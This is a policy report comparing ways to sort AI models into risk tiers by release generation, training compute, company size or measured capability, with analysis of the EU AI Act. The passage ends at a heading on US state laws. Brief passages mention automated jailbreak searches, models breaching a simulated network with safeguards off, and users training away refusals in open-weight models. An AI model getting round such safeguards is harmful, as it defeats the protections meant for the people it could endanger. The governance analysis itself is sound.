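# Sorting AI models into risk tiers: by release generation or by measured capability

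## What a risk tier is and what it is used for

A risk tier is a class of artificial intelligence (AI) models that are subject to the same duties, with stricter duties for more dangerous classes. Most of the thousands of AI models released so far could do little damage even if someone tried to cause harm with them, but a few might help a person make a biological weapon or break into a company's network. Governments and AI companies want strict duties for those few, such as testing before release, protection against theft and limits on access, but not for models like spam filters. Sorting models into tiers is the usual way to specify which duties apply to which models.

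The sorting matters because the duties are expensive. Before the American developer OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models in July 2026, it used more than 700,000 chip-hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks, prompts that defeat a model's refusals across many kinds of request. OpenAI reports this figure in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the models, and acknowledges there that its stronger blocks on cyber requests can get in the way of harmless users. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos et al., 2025), a memo that grew out of an expert meeting at Oxford, makes the general point that such measures often cost a lot and stop people using AI as they would like. A university group that trains a small translation model could not afford such a search, and running one would not make anyone safer.

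### Threshold, test and duty

A risk tier consists of a threshold that separates one class of models from the next, a test of whether a given model has crossed it, and the duties that apply once it has. Developers and officials are left to argue over every model if a law sets a threshold without a workable test, and nobody has to act on a test result that carries no duties.

It helps to set a tier's threshold before the model exists. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of companies that build the most capable models (usually called frontier models), gives two reasons in its *Issue Brief* on thresholds. Protection against the gravest harms can take a long time and a lot of money to prepare, and a company that decides case by case will find it harder to weigh safety against the benefits of release. Caputo and colleagues add that someone has to choose how much risk is too much, which they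 regard as a political question. As of mid-2025, governments had largely left that choice to the companies.

Laboratories that handle germs are a familiar example of all three parts. In the United States, they work at one of four biosafety levels. *Biosafety Levels*, a guide from the federal health department's preparedness office (ASPR), describes the levels roughly as follows.

| Level | What the laboratory studies | Some of what it must have |
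|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Agents not known to cause disease consistently in healthy adults | Standard good practice, surfaces that are easy to clean |
| BSL-2 | Moderate-risk agents, dangerous if inhaled, swallowed or in contact with skin | Eye-wash stations, self-closing doors with locks, equipment to decontaminate waste |
| BSL-3 | Agents that may spread through the air and cause potentially lethal infection | Biosafety cabinets for every experiment, air flow directed into the laboratory |
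| BSL-4 | Agents with a high risk of airborne infection and life-threatening disease, with no vaccine or treatment | An isolated zone or separate building, tightly controlled access, and air-supplied suits or sealed cabinets |

The middle column lists the thresholds, and the right-hand column lists the duties. The test is a risk assessment that staff do before the work starts. They establish what the biological agent can do, which steps of the experiment could expose someone to it, how likely exposure is to cause an infection, and how bad that infection would be.

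The biosafety level depends on the experiment as well as the germ. The trade magazine Lab Manager says scientists can handle the same organism at different levels depending on the procedure, volume and concentration. Organisms are ranked separately into risk groups, and St. Olaf College warns its laboratory users in *Risk Groups* that the levels correlate with these groups but are not equal to them. The national manual that defines the levels, CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, is advisory, and its core principle is to assess each protocol.

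AI risk tiers can borrow two features of biosafety levels. Biologists assign an agent to a level by what it can do to people, not by how recently researchers isolated it or how much that work cost. They also tie each level to specific equipment and practices, so a laboratory manager knows what to buy. Assessment has to work differently for AI, because a laboratory can examine every experiment in advance, whereas the developer of a general-purpose model will never see most of what its users do with it. An AI tier therefore has to apply to the model itself and account for the worst things users could plausibly get it to do.

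### What a classification can be used for

The mildest use of a tier is to decide which models to examine more closely. Models below the threshold are exempt, and models above it get an examination that may well find nothing wrong. The Frontier Model Forum thinks this is the most one can ask of a threshold on training compute, the amount of calculation used to make a model. Legislators have gone further: *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) records that the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25 operations, and that a US executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold at 10^26. When a threshold is used only as a filter, flagging a harmless model is a less serious error than missing a dangerous one, because the harmless model's developer just has to do some extra testing, while the dangerous model may not be examined at all.

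A tier can also determine the safeguards, the measures that reduce the risk from a capability. OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, has a level called High and a level above it called Critical. In August 2026 the company announced that it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity for a forthcoming model, Astra. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists the controls that OpenAI described: isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, stronger encryption of the model's files, and more monitoring. OpenAI also paused any work with Astra that did not meet the new requirements. It took these steps before release and before a final rating, so a tier can govern what a company does internally. Caputo and colleagues would assign a provisional tier even earlier, before training begins, because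 someone could steal a partly trained model too.

Developers can also use a risk tier to decide who may use a model. On 5 November 2026, OpenAI announced *GPT‑6 Cyber*, a model for finding security flaws and developing fixes. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating*, only vetted customers in an access programme named Daybreak Red could get it, and at first only some of them. OpenAI said its researchers had used the model to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, its maker, classed as high severity. People who repair browsers need this ability as much as people who attack them, so the obvious compromise is to vet users rather than switch the ability off.

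*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* criticizes existing thresholds for directing what developers do while barely addressing who downstream may obtain a capability. OpenAI's conduct partly supports this criticism. The company does restrict access, but a model's rating alone does not determine who gets it. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the newsletter writer thezvi quotes at length from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026), the safety report for a newer pair of models. GPT-6.2 Astra has the same Critical rating as GPT-6 Cyber, yet OpenAI planned to reserve only a configuration with fewer cyber refusals for the Daybreak Red group. The two models therefore reached users on different terms, which can be learned only from the access rules.

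Anyone who proposes a threshold should say which of these uses it is for, because a measure good enough to decide whom to inspect may be much too rough to decide which hospital or security firm is denied access.

### Models and uses

Lawmakers can also classify uses of AI, as the EU AI Act does alongside its rules on models. The Act bans some practices, such as social scoring, and allows high-risk uses under conditions. High-risk uses include ranking job applicants and judging whether someone should get a loan. These rules depend on the use rather than the model's capability, so a hiring tool is high-risk even if it runs on a weak model, and a powerful model does not make writing poems a high-risk use.

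The two kinds of classification can apply to the same product, but they address different problems. Rules on use work reasonably well when the user is a bank or an employer that regulators can find and that has a compliance department. They do much less to stop a criminal who wants to attack a power company, because the criminal is already willing to break the law. Regulators can still reach the developer in that case, so rules have to apply to the model before the criminal gets access to it. This report covers only the classification of models.

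### Compute, capability and risk

Developers make a model by adjusting a very large set of numbers, its parameters, until it predicts its training data well. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that this takes. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication. For the usual kind of language model there is a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training text

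A token is a word or a piece of one. The factor of six is the sum of about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out how the parameter should change. Training a model with 100 billion parameters (10^11) on 10 trillion tokens (10^13) would thus take about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, a little under the European threshold.

More compute has tended to make models more capable because it allows a larger model, more training text or both, and models' predictions have improved fairly regularly as these increase. Developers can use these regularities, known as scaling laws, to estimate what a model will be able to do before they train it. Caputo and colleagues note that the pattern fits less well for specialised models, such as those for biological research, and for reasoning models, which gain ability by working longer on each answer after training is over. The Frontier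 Model Forum adds that better algorithms can produce dangerous results with less compute than people had thought necessary, while some very large models turn out to have only harmless abilities.

A dangerous capability is something a model can do, or help a person do, that could cause severe harm. A model can sometimes help with a harmful task that it can't complete by itself. In OpenAI's tests, two of the GPT-5.6 models could find software vulnerabilities and pieces of the code that exploits them, which would help a skilled attacker, but they could not carry out a whole attack on a well-defended target alone.

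When the concern is how much a model could help a person, the relevant measure is uplift, which is how much better the person does with the model than with the other tools available (the baseline). Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5 in 100 beginners complete a difficult laboratory step with an internet search and 20 in 100 complete it with a new model. The uplift is 15 percentage points. If the testers instead use as the baseline a free model with which 18 in 100 already succeed, the uplift falls to 2 points, although the new model hasn't changed.

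Developers safeguard models by training them to refuse dangerous requests, running separate programs that check for dangerous answers and block them, vetting users, and protecting the model's files from theft. Most of these safeguards depend on the model staying on the developer's own computers. Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so users can leave out the monitoring and train away the refusals. The developer also cannot recall copies that have already been downloaded.

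A model's risk depends on more than its capability. Two equally capable models have very different chances of being used in an attack if one is behind vetting and monitoring and the other is free to download. Caputo and colleagues would prefer to define tiers by expected harm, the severity of each possible harm weighted by its probability. In their example, a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable where a 5% chance would not.

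If anyone could reliably calculate risk itself, there would be little reason to use another measure. Aviation regulators can set a limit on catastrophic failures per flight hour because they have long records of how aircraft fail, but no such record exists for AI. The Frontier Model Forum therefore treats capability as a proxy for risk that is closer than compute and easier to measure than risk itself.

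A British test shows how far a model's capability can be from the risk it poses. In December 2026 the AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates models, reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken through its hardest simulated company network, called Zero Energy. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A setup error had put the models further inside the network than the testers intended, though without login credentials. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* adds that the network had no human defenders and that the models ran without the safeguards that normally block such work. The results are strong evidence of a capability, but estimating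 the risk would also require knowing how often a real attacker could get past the safeguards, find a way in and stay ahead of a security team.

A model can be more capable of causing harm than another and still behave more safely. OpenAI says in its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra that the model responds more safely to difficult requests than GPT-5.6 Sol does, although it is much better at hacking. That is the company's own assessment, and the safer behaviour offers little protection if someone steals the model and removes the training that makes it refuse.

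### One version number, two models

Suppose a developer releases two models in the same month under the same version number, and only one of them can run a cyberattack unaided. Sorting by release generation treats models alike if they came out together or share a name, so the same duties would apply to both. Either the weaker model would then have safeguards it does not need, or the stronger one would lack safeguards it does need. Sorting by measured capability would apply different duties to each, but it requires testing both models to find out which is which.

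So far, models in the same release generation have sometimes, but not always, shared a risk tier. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 as a flagship and two successively cheaper models, and treated all three as High in both cybersecurity and biology, so sorting by version number would have worked. For GPT-6.2, it would have worked in cybersecurity, where Astra and Sol are both Critical, but not in AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research), where only Astra reached High.

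The GPT-6 models are harder to sort. OpenAI released Astra in early September 2026 and two cheaper models, Sol and Luna, on 22 September. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) describes both as less powerful than Astra. They may still belong in the same tier for cyberattacks, because the threshold is fixed and a weaker model can still reach it. OpenAI put the cheapest GPT-5.6 model in the same class as its flagship, even though it was weaker.

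## Choosing what to sort by: release generation, training compute, company size or measured capability

A legislature or company that wants risk tiers must choose which property to sort models by. Release generation, training compute, company size and measured capability all have serious support. Sorting by company size, usually measured by revenue or spending, puts all of a large developer's models in the stricter tier.

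### Six tests for a basis

The basis for sorting models into tiers should track risk, so that the strict duties fall on the dangerous models. It should be cheap to measure, because it has to be applied to every model, including the thousands that are harmless. Developers should have the result before release, and preferably before training, while they can still plan their security. The basis should also be hard to evade, so that developers can't move a model to a lower tier without making it less dangerous. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, include these four tests among the features that make a metric useful to regulators.

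Lawyers would want the basis for sorting to make clear which models a law covers. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, warns that if this is vague, cautious companies will do more than the law requires and others will break it unintentionally. The basis should also cover dangers that nobody has listed yet. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, expect more capable models to have dangerous abilities that no existing model has shown, and a list of known threats cannot include those.

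These tests conflict. Heim and Koessler observe that the easiest metrics to measure are often worse proxies for risk. The grades in the table are rough judgements, explained under each basis below.

| Basis | Tracks risk | Cheap to measure | Known before release | Hard to evade | Legal certainty | Covers unlisted dangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release generation | Fair | Good | Fair | Poor | Poor | Good |
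| Training compute | Fair | Good | Good | Fair | Good | Fair |
| Company size | Poor | Good | Good | Fair | Good | Fair |
| Measured capability | Good | Poor | Fair | Fair | Poor | Poor |

Measured capability is the only basis that is a good guide to risk, but it rates poorly on three of the other five criteria. Training compute is only a fair guide to risk, but it doesn't rate poorly on any of the criteria.

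### Release generation

The argument for sorting by generation is that leading companies have tended to reach similar levels of ability with similar amounts of compute. Transformer's 2024 newsletter article *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* describes OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, Google's Gemini 1.0 and Meta's Llama 3.1 as one wave of models. If one model in a wave turns out to be good at finding security flaws, the others probably are too, and regulators could act on all of them before the slowest set of tests is finished.

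A rule that applies to the newest wave of models also stays current without being amended, unlike a fixed numerical threshold. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* gives the example of American export controls on supercomputers in the 1990s. Officials defined a supercomputer by how many operations per second it could theoretically perform, and had to raise the figure repeatedly as ordinary computers got faster. Eventually the measure itself became obsolete, and for several years the controls did little at best. AI can change a lot in the time it takes to amend a federal regulation, which can be a few months to several years.

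The best argument for this basis is that it covers dangers nobody has foreseen. The same paper discusses definitions with an "epistemic element", which separate models that regulators understand from models they do not. American chemical law works this way. The Environmental Protection Agency lists the substances that companies have manufactured in the country. Any other substance counts as new and needs a licence before anyone can manufacture it, so officials do not have to guess what harm it might do. An AI model could likewise start in the strict class and leave it once regulators understood it well enough. Deciding when they did would be difficult, and would require either a proxy or an official with the power to choose.

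Two existing definitions of a frontier model could serve as a rule. The Frontier Model Forum counts a general-purpose model as frontier if, on either ordinary benchmarks or tests of high-risk capabilities, it outperforms all other models that have been widely used for at least 12 months. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, quote that definition and offer a similar one, which covers general-purpose models whose performance on a broad set of general benchmarks is no more than a year behind the best. Their definition also covers systems, meaning a model together with the software around it.

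The definition of Brundage and colleagues can be written as a formula. Let S(t) be the best score that any model has reached by date t. A model with score c is then in the class if

c ≥ S(t − 1 year)

Suppose the best score was 100 a year ago and is 120 now. Every model that scores 100 or more is in the class. If the best score reaches 140 next year, the threshold rises to 120, and a model that scores 110 drops out of the class even though it hasn't changed. The Forum's version sets the threshold by models in wide use, so a powerful model that a company shares with only a few customers does not raise it.

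Both definitions require someone to test the model and compare it with its rivals, regardless of its name or release date. A workable generation rule is therefore a kind of capability rule, but one that measures mostly general ability and has a moving threshold. Applying it takes little extra work because developers usually run general benchmarks anyway. But they can only run them after training, and a competitor's release in the meantime can shift the threshold, so a company planning a model cannot be sure which class it will be in when it is finished.

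A rule based on version names would be much worse, since developers choose those names for marketing. If stricter duties began at GPT-7, OpenAI could avoid them by calling its next model GPT-6.9.

Waves are also hard to tell apart when releases come every few weeks. OpenAI's launches from GPT-6 Astra to the GPT-6.2 pair all came between September and November 2026, and could count as one wave or four. Even Transformer's example is unclear, because GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and Llama 3.1 sixteen months later, in July 2024. If the two performed equally well, Llama 3.1 would fail the Forum's test, because it would have to outperform GPT-4, but it would pass the test of Brundage and colleagues, because it matched the best model of a year earlier.

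The most serious objection is that the size of the class depends on the speed of progress. Brundage and colleagues concede this about their own definition. In the invented example, if the best score had risen only from 100 to 102, the class would contain only the few models within two points of the leader. If it had jumped from 100 to 160, the class would include models 60 points behind. If progress stopped for a year, the Forum's class could shrink to a single model. These changes in size don't depend on how many models could help someone attack a hospital. A model that could do so last year still can after better models come out, but it may no longer be in the class.

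The EU AI Act also sets a standard relative to a generation of models. Under the Act, a model has high-impact capabilities if it is at least as capable as the most advanced models. Heim and Koessler interpret "the most advanced models" as a group that changes as new models are released, arguing that legislators would have named a date if they had wanted to fix the comparison to one.

People sometimes name a class after a well-known model, as in "Mythos-class", from Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Such labels mix generation with capability, because they refer to a particular release but include a rival's model only if it is about as capable. The capability threshold is also fixed, so a model that reaches it three years later still counts, even if it is far behind the leading models by then.

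California legislators tried something similar in an early version of SB 1047, a bill the governor later vetoed. It covered models likely to perform at least as well as one trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that this clause was meant to catch later models that needed less compute to reach the same level. The clause relied on general benchmarks, though, and a model might match an older one at summarising documents without matching it at breaking into networks. A class label is useful in a law only if the law also specifies which abilities to compare and how to test them.

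### Training compute

Heim and Koessler make the main case for sorting by training compute. A developer can estimate it before training from the model's design and the amount of data. Companies have a strong incentive to estimate it accurately because training runs are so expensive. In 2024 they put the cost of rented chips at about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26. Firms that rent out computing power can check how much a customer used without seeing the model or its training data. A developer that uses less compute to avoid a higher tier will get a less capable model if it uses the same method, whereas it may be able to lower its score on a particular benchmark without giving up much.

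Heim and Koessler call training compute a very crude proxy for risk. More compute goes with lower loss, which means fewer errors when the model predicts its data. Lower loss goes with greater capability, and greater capability goes with greater risk. Each of these correlations is imperfect, and the imperfections compound. If each correlation were 0.8, for instance, and each step depended only on the one before, the correlation between compute and risk would be about 0.51 (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) under simple assumptions.

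They therefore want regulators to use the compute threshold only as a first filter. A developer whose model crosses it should have to notify the authorities, test the model and assess its risks. The required safeguards should then depend on the test results. In general, they think a crude measure should trigger duties that are light and easy to reverse. They would let some precautions, such as protecting the model's files, start at the threshold, as long as the developer can drop them if the tests find little danger.

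Their paper partly answers Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker was then head of Cohere For AI, the research arm of the developer Cohere, and Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* summarised her argument for policymakers. She complains that no government has explained why it set its compute threshold at 10^25 or 10^26. Larger models do produce more toxic text and leak more memorised data, but Hooker notes that these effects appear far below either threshold.

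She also doubts that anyone can predict which abilities will appear at a given scale. Scaling laws forecast loss fairly well, but researchers often fit them to fewer than 100 models, and the laws predict some skills better than others. Coding ability has risen quite predictably with compute. Other abilities have improved erratically, so a regulator concerned about biological weapons can't be sure that the relevant abilities will improve as predictably as coding.

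Hooker's best-known examples are small models that beat large ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperformed Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion. Aya 23 8B outperformed BLOOM 176B despite having 4.5% as many parameters. These examples show that parameter counts are a bad basis for sorting models, and that data and training methods can matter more than size. They are weaker evidence about compute, because a small model can use as much training compute as a large one if its developer trains it on far more data.

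Heim and Koessler accept many of these limits but reply that Hooker misdescribes the rules, since the American and European thresholds mainly triggered reporting and testing. That is a good response to the objection that compute is a poor basis for a final judgement of risk, because nobody in this exchange wants to use it that way. It is a less convincing defence of using compute to choose which models to examine, since small models with surprising abilities are the most likely to be missed.

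Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with a relative one, in which regulators rank each year's models on an index of several measures and examine the top 5 to 10%. She compares this to the European poverty line, which statisticians set at 60% of median income so that it moves as incomes change. Her approach would give safety institutes a steady number of models to examine and would cover some models already in use. But like a rule that selects the newest wave of models, it doesn't account for how many models are dangerous. Regulators examining the top 5% would do so even in a year when no model was dangerous, and would miss most of the dangerous models in a year when 20% were.

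Counting the operations is difficult. Hooker points out that the rules did not explain how to treat models that use only some of their parameters for each word, or training split into separate stages. Heim and Koessler think these details matter little while the compute used for the largest runs grows about fourfold a year, because most new models will soon be well above any threshold. That is reasonable for the leading developers, but a developer whose model falls just below the threshold has an incentive to dispute how every stage is counted.

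A newer problem is the compute that models use when people run them. Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training, the main training run, partly because later adjustments usually took around 1% as much compute. That advice is now out of date, as Brundage and colleagues reported that two other uses of compute had become more important by January 2026: reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for its successes, and the calculation a model does while working on each answer.

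Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests that an ability that takes 10^26 operations of training in a model that answers straight away might need only 10^24 in a model that tries many answers or reasons at length. These figures are illustrative, not measured, but a hundredfold difference would move a model from well above the European threshold to well below it. Ansari compares the European and American thresholds with Britain's voluntary approach and finds that none of them imposes a duty based on the compute used to run a model.

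Transformer suggested in 2024 that regulators could also count the compute used to run a model. It is not clear what they would count, because this compute varies with every customer and question, whereas training compute is fixed once training ends. A developer cannot report it before release, and a user with more money can always buy more. Including it would give up the main advantage of training compute, which is that everyone knows the number early.

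Developers have other ways to stay below the compute threshold. Ansari cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos, who identify three besides relying on heavy computation when the model is used: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models, and expanding a model instead of training a new one. Compute is easier to verify than most things about a model, but checks on the reported numbers are weak. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the European, American and British arrangements all relied on companies' own figures, with no independent technical check. Cloud companies' billing records could already provide such a check, but one company's records do not cover work done with another or on the developer's own machines.

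Sorting by compute offers some protection against unlisted dangers, because it covers every very large model, whatever its abilities turn out to be. It misses dangers that come from specialised data or from heavy use of a small model.

### Company size

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in 2025 for entity-based regulation, which puts duties on the developer as a whole instead of on each model. Many of the duties that matter concern how a company behaves, such as protecting its files, keeping records, reporting accidents and deciding who has the authority to stop a release. Writing about audits, Brundage and colleagues argue that risk comes from software, hardware and a company's way of making decisions together, and that a model can do harm even if the company never releases it. An auditor who examines one model at a time may miss all of this.

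Company size is also convenient to sort by, because companies already report revenue in their accounts and know well before a release whether they will be over the line. They do not need a new classification every time they change a model. The rule does not cover start-ups and university groups, but it does cover models that a large company keeps for its own staff, whatever dangers they turn out to have. European law already uses size to regulate online platforms, requiring those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they pose to society.

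Sorting by company size can miss a small developer with a dangerous model. Training gets cheaper as chips improve, and Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the amount of computation a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, a $70 million training run would cost about $9 million a little over six years later. Small developers can afford to train specialised biological tools sooner, because these generally take about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models. A small company can also take a large open-weight model and train it further for much less than the original cost.

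A revenue threshold can apply too late, because a new company can raise money from investors, train a powerful model and release it before it has sold anything. A threshold based on research spending would cover such a company earlier. A large firm could evade either threshold by moving the work into a separate company, so the law has to count firms under common ownership together.

A rule based on company size can also be too broad. A large developer's translation tool would carry the same duties as its most capable hacking model unless the law added a condition about the model itself. Revenue is a poor guide to which models need testing and a security team, though it is useful for identifying the developers that can afford them.

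### Measured capability

A capability threshold sorts models directly by whether they can do what people are worried about, such as giving someone clear instructions for making a deadly and contagious pathogen. In February 2025 the Frontier Model Forum found that capability thresholds were the most common kind of threshold in companies' own safety policies.

A capability threshold also works better when training methods change. If researchers find a way to train an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the compute, the model still crosses the threshold. How strict the duties are depends on how dangerous the model is rather than how large it is. The rule is meant to reduce danger, and a developer that tests honestly can avoid the stricter tier only by making its model less dangerous.

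However, a developer can run the tests before release but not before training, so it cannot use them to decide how well to guard a training run that is about to start. The tests are also expensive. Transformer argues that testing every new model would ruin many start-ups and produce thousands of evaluations of predictably harmless models. It might catch a few dangerous models that a compute filter would miss, but the cost of finding each one would be very high.

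Tests also cover only the threats someone thought to include. According to Brundage and colleagues, outside evaluators with access to private information have concentrated on biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks and on deception. A model dangerous in some other way could score low on all of those tests and end up in the lowest tier. Sorting by release generation has its clearest advantage here, because it puts an unfamiliar model under scrutiny before anyone knows what to look for.

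The result also depends on who tests the model and how hard they try. A tester who gives up early will measure less capability than one who spends a month improving the prompts and tools. Most developers test their own models, and they have a commercial interest in a low rating. Outside evaluators are more independent, but they need the developer's goodwill to get access to its next model. There are also few of them. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the specialised organisations employ a few hundred people full-time on frontier AI.

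Measured capability gives companies less certainty than training compute does. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* cites the revoked American executive order, which referred to models with "high levels of performance" at tasks that seriously threaten security. Two competent experts would be much more likely to disagree about whether a model met that description than about whether its training had used more than 10^26 operations. A law can reduce the problem by naming particular tests and scores, but officials would then have to replace them as models improved or developers learned to tune their models to the tests.

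### A cheap filter followed by capability tests

Because of these trade-offs, many authors sort models in two steps, using a different basis for each. Heim and Koessler propose a compute filter followed by capability tests, as does Transformer. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) similarly argues that compute and capability thresholds have different functions and cannot replace each other. Ansari is more critical of compute but still accepts it as a preliminary screen.

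The scheme would use estimated training compute as an easy first filter, then use measured capability to set safeguards, where accuracy matters more. A developer estimates the compute for a planned model. If the estimate is below the threshold, the developer has no further duties under the scheme. If it is above, the developer notifies the regulator and protects the model's files during training. Once the model is trained, testers measure its dangerous capabilities, and the results determine its safeguards. If the model turns out to be harmless, the developer can drop the precautions and carry on much as if it had never crossed the threshold.

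Suppose, to use invented numbers, that developers release 1,000 models in a year and 10 of them are dangerous. The compute filter selects 30 models, including 8 of the dangerous ones, and the tests identify 7 of those 8. Testers have examined 30 models instead of 1,000, but missed 3 of the 10 dangerous ones. One of the three passed a test it should have failed. The filter excluded the other two, so better tests would not have caught them.

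Regulators can reduce that second kind of miss by adding other criteria for testing. Brundage and colleagues suggest several thresholds, one for general ability and others for dangers in particular fields, such as biology. Meeting any one of them would be enough, so a biological model could qualify for testing even if it had used little compute and did badly on general benchmarks. Company size could be another criterion, as could outperforming anything already in wide use.

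A law that joins such conditions with "or" covers more models than one that joins them with "and", and the Californian bill went from the first to the second. The early version covered a model that had used enough compute or was likely to perform as well as one that had, so it could include a capable model that had needed little compute. After complaints that the bill would hold back innovation, legislators removed the performance condition and required that the model had used enough compute and had cost more than $100 million to train. The final version would have avoided burdening developers of cheaper models, but it would also have excluded capable models that had needed little compute.

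Each additional criterion that can qualify a model for testing also brings in more harmless models. Brundage and colleagues suggest that technically skilled regulators could quickly exempt models that plainly do not need testing. That would help, but it depends on staff who are in short supply, and companies may find it hard to predict how officials will use their discretion.

The two-stage scheme also protects less against unlisted dangers than the filter alone might suggest. A compute or newest-generation filter can flag an unfamiliar model for testing before anyone knows what is wrong with it. But if the testers then run only their standard tests for biology and hacking, they may clear the model and lift its precautions without having looked for the danger. To keep the filter's benefit, they would need to spend some time exploring what the model can do without a fixed list, and the law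 would have to specify what happens if they find something that no tier describes.

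## How current laws decide which models are covered

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois all use training compute as the first test of which models their laws cover. They disagree about how high to set the threshold and whether small developers should have the same duties as large ones. The most important difference is that European officials can add a dangerous model below the threshold to the strict class, while the three American laws exclude any model below theirs, whatever it can do.

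### The European route

The EU AI Act has extra duties for general-purpose models "with systemic risk", a class legally defined by capability. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the Act's wording as of 27 July 2026, a model is in this class if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Assessors should establish this with suitable technical tools, including benchmarks, but the article doesn't specify a benchmark or passing score.

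The EU AI Act presumes, without requiring a test, that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. According to *Recital 111*, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's rules, such thresholds should be strong predictors of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk. If Heim and Koessler are right that compute is a very crude proxy, 10^25 does not meet that standard. A crude threshold does less damage if companies can contest the result and officials can add the models it misses, and *Article 52* allows both.

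1. The provider, the company responsible for the model, notifies the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the test, or of learning that it will.
2. With its notification, the provider may argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics.
3. The Commission considers the arguments. If it finds them too weak, the model stays in the class.
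4. The Commission may also designate a model itself, including one below the compute line, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel.
5. The provider of a designated model may ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons, and again six months after any refusal.

The first step can come before training. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, a law firm's copy of an explanatory paragraph in the EU AI Act, states that training a general-purpose model takes considerable planning and that companies allocate the compute in advance. The Commission can therefore learn about a model before it can be tested.

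The rebuttal in the second step is narrow. Suppose a company used 2 × 10^25 FLOP on outdated methods and produced a model that performs worse than free models from two years earlier. The company would have a decent case that the model adds no systemic risk. A company whose model can find and exploit security flaws would have a much weaker case, however few customers it has. The provider bears the burden of proof, which makes sense because it has the test results and the Commission may not.

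A model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP can enter the class in two ways. First, the capability test applies at any level of compute, so a provider that judges its small model to match the leading ones must notify the Commission. This depends on the provider being honest and agreeing with the Commission about what counts as a match. Second, the Commission can designate the model, and must consider the criteria in an annex to the Act when doing so.

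The list in Prighter's *Annex XIII* begins with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the compute used for training, which the Commission can also estimate from the cost, time or energy of training. It then covers the kinds of input and output the model handles. The European Commission's recital also mentions the model's autonomy and its number of business and end users.

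The list of criteria meant to correct the compute threshold oddly starts with parameters, data and compute. A small model that is unusually good at hacking would look harmless on all three. The Commission can still designate it, because the decision rests on an overall assessment of whether the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the leading models. But a company contesting the decision could cite the first three criteria.

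The word "impact" also lets the Commission classify a model by how many people use it. During the negotiations, the Council of the EU circulated a compromise proposal that based the initial classification on training compute and the number of business users. The final text uses both. Compute creates the presumption in Article 51, while Annex XIII has the Commission presume that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users there have access to it. That impact is only one of the criteria for designation, so a popular model does not enter the class automatically. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Fernandez Llorca, Noroozian and Gomez, 2025) proposes a method for measuring a model's reach so that it can count towards classification. The paper defines reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model,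 and would have providers report it once it passes a set level. It focuses on harm that grows with use, such as a biased model giving slanted answers to millions of people, and notes that such a model need not be near the frontier. Reach is a reasonable basis for classifying models by that kind of harm, but a poor one for dangerous capabilities, since a single customer could use a model to run a cyberattack.

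No official record of a designation or a rebuttal has turned up as of December 2026, but this is only weak evidence that there have been none. The European Commission must publish a list of the models in the class, but it may protect trade secrets, and Article 52 doesn't require it to publish a provider's arguments. Nobody outside the Commission can therefore tell yet how strictly it would apply the word "exceptionally", or how dangerous a small model would have to be before the Commission designated it.

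Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the Act builds uncertainty into the law instead of resolving it, and that "systemic risk" has become a flexible but uncertain legal category. The criticism is fair for models below the compute threshold, because their providers have no number that settles their status. But a provider that plans to use 10^26 FLOP knows its model will be covered unless it tries to rebut that classification. The uncertainty also makes it possible to cover a dangerous model that legislators did not foresee.

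### The three state laws

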